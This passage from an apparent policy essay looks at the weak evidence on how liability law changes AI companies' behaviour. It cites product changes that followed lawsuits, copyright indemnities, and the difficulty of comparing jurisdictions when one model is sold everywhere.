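None of these studies measures AI companies. The direct evidence about AI companies, which includes formal models and changes in company practice, is much weaker. For example, Tsoy's model of a developer that sells to competing businesses shows which responses are consistent with profit-seeking. It can't show how large those responses are, because its results follow from its assumptions rather than from observed prices or accidents.

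Companies have changed their products after lawsuits. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, a month after the parents of a teenager who died by suicide sued the company. Character.AI, which faced lawsuits from Megan Garcia and others, announced in October 2025 that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. The timing suggests that the lawsuits mattered, but regulators and journalists were also pressing both companies, so the effect of liability can't be separated from the effect of that pressure. Pressures other than liability can be strong, as when Anthropic searched its own test records in July 2026 in response to a rival's disclosure rather than a claim for damages.

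Developers have promised to cover copyright claims against their customers, which shows that they will take on legal risk to win business, but not that their models have become less likely to copy protected work.

California's AB 316 and the new European directive may eventually allow a proper comparison, because they take effect at different times in different places. But a developer often sells the same model everywhere. If a law in one state leads it to improve the model, customers in every other state benefit too, which leaves no unaffected group for comparison.

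A local liability law could backfire if companies charge the same price everywhere. Galasso and Luo cite work by Helland and colleagues on drug companies that can't vary their prices by state. If a small state shifts liability from doctors to the manufacturer, the price there barely changes, and doctors, with less to fear, prescribe more of a risky drug. Likewise, a small state that shifted liability from deployers to model developers might see more use of risky agents. Deployers' responses would be easier to measure than developers', because a bank or hospital in one state can tighten its agent's permissions while similar businesses in other states leave theirs unchanged.
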